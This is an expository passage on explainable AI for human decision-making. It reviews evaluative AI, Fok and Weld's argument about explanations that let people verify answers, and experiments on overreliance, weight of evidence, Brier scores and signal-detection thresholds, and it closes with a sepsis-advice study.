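Medical programs were already giving feedback on doctors' own plans and diagnoses in the 1980s. ATTENDING critiqued an anesthesiologist's plan for a patient. At Stanford, Greg Cooper's NESTOR critiqued a doctor's diagnoses of calcium disorders, and Curt Langlotz adapted ONCOCIN, a program that advised on cancer treatment, to compare the doctor's treatment plan with its own and explain why they differed. Critiquing let doctors think first, as cognitive forcing does. But a critique based on differences from the program's own plan still supports a particular recommendation, whereas Miller wants evidence on any option the doctor considers.

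Miller thinks evaluative AI suits important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider, rather than every decision. He admits that it will probably take more mental effort than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

### Whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue instead that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that the person can use it to verify the AI's answer. Their main example is the highlighted path in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes. Finding a path is slow, but checking one is quick, so a person can accept the correct paths and solve only the mazes where the AI failed.

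The same kind of explanation can let people check an answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia confirms where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for the special effects leaves open whether a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results:

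| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Did the person and AI together beat both alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did with only the AI's answer and confidence | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. Most of the failures involved feature scores or highlights, so the table contains little evidence about other explanations that people cannot check.

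An explanation can expose an obvious flaw without showing the right answer, for instance if an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Some experiments have found that this helps. But such obvious flaws are rare, and an AI can be right for a bad reason, which may lead the person to reject a correct answer. Verification can also work in only one direction. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the person can see that the route is wrong, but this doesn't prove that there is no other route.

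An explanation also doesn't have to allow a complete check. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of a path would still save enough effort to help. But if the task is to find the nearest of three exits, they predict that people would need the shortest path to each exit, not just a path to one. They have not tested either prediction, but the second is close to Miller's argument for showing evidence on every option.

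Fok and Weld give faithfulness a smaller role than most of the field does. For a single decision, an explanation unrelated to how the AI found its answer can be useful if it lets the person check that answer, while a faithful list of a large model's weights may be useless. They limit this claim to people making decisions with advice. Someone debugging or auditing a model still needs to know what the model did.

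### Tests of evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled comparison. They asked 302 people whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. A model calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each price, using

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature at this price / probability of the feature at other prices)

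Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are in a good location, compared with 20% of other houses. A good location is then evidence for a high price, with a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If 10% of high-priced houses are old, compared with 40% of others, being old has a weight of log ¼, or about −1.4. For an old house in a good location, the weights add up to about −0.3, which is slight evidence against a high price.

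One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about the price it predicted. Another saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence about all three prices but no prediction. The model was wrong about half of the houses. People stated how likely each price was. The Brier score measures how far these probabilities were from the truth, so lower is better.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
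|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the task (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the model's prediction reduced agreement with its wrong answers by about 20 percentage points, both for people who saw evidence on all three prices and for people who saw evidence on only one. Those who saw evidence on all three disagreed with fewer of the model's right answers than those who saw evidence on one, though with more than people who saw the prediction. They took no extra time. However, people could not check the evidence. For one house whose price was high, all the evidence favored a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, and every participant chose medium.

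*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported a less encouraging result. 375 participants in Germany estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. The evaluative group had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against.

| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
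| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average Brier score, close to the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, however, so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made estimates worse. The evaluative group also took longer than people who saw only a recommendation, and only 63% of it opened the evidence for all four people. When participants described how they had decided, those without an AI mentioned 3.1 of the facts about each person on average, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Having evidence available may have led people to examine the case less closely themselves, the opposite of what Miller intended. But each participant made only four estimates, and none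 was an expert.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) looked at the kinds of mistakes people make. The study showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, while others explored the evidence without one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got a recommendation needed less evidence before they answered yes.

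Suppose, for example, that two forensic analysts each examine 100 files that match a suspect and 100 that do not.

| | Matches found | False matches | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analyst | 50 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 134 of 200 |
| Less cautious analyst | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 134 of 200 |

The two analysts are equally accurate, but the less cautious one would wrongly accuse far more people. Signal detection theory separates an analyst's sensitivity from their threshold for declaring a match. If *Z* converts a rate into its position on a normal curve, sensitivity is *Z*(matches found) − *Z*(false matches), which is about 1 for both analysts. The threshold is −½ × [*Z*(matches found) + *Z*(false matches)], which is about 0.5 for the cautious analyst and −0.5 for the other.

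In Benk and Miller's experiment, recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. The threshold also fell when people could explore other interpretations but still saw a recommendation. People who could explore interpretations without seeing a recommendation had about the same threshold as people with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Whether the lower threshold is harmful depends on the task. Participants were cautious to begin with. In screening for a dangerous disease, a few more false alarms might be acceptable if more cases are found.

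In tests so far, withholding a recommendation can reduce overreliance, but only Le and colleagues found that it improved decisions. People may also want a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of medical emergencies, participants rated both a summary of the information and a summary with a recommendation as more effective than no AI support, but they significantly preferred only the summary with a recommendation to no support.

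### When the AI is much better than the person

If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, hiding the AI's answer will almost certainly cause mistakes. Hiding it can also lower accuracy when the gap is much smaller. In Le and colleagues' experiment, showing evidence on all three prices instead of a prediction made people about 21 points less likely to agree with wrong answers, but about 7 points less likely to agree with right ones. This was worthwhile because the model was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a better model, withholding the prediction would lower accuracy once the model was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who departed from a wrong prediction chose the right price.

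*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) shows how rejecting good advice lowers accuracy. People knew that the AI was 85% accurate, but concern about how they looked to others made them follow it 4.5 percentage points less often. The answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, as expected from giving up a 60-point advantage in 4.5% of cases.

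Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions at scale. Fok and Weld ask whether a person should be involved at all when the AI is far better than the person, since someone who trusts it blindly is hardly overseeing it. A hospital might still withhold some recommendations so that its doctors keep learning, as participants did in Gajos and Mamykina's study, but it would have to weigh this against worse decisions for current patients.

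One compromise is to vary the support from case to case. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Kornowicz describes a 2023 experiment in which Ma and colleagues reduced overreliance by always showing people an explanation but showing the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right.

Such a system has to identify the cases in which the AI is better than the person, and the AI's average performance may not be enough to do this. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested a model for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In past records, the model's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had chosen, but this advantage was less certain in complex cases, where doctors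 most wanted help. In the experiment, clinicians who used the model's advice did not make significantly better decisions than clinicians working alone.
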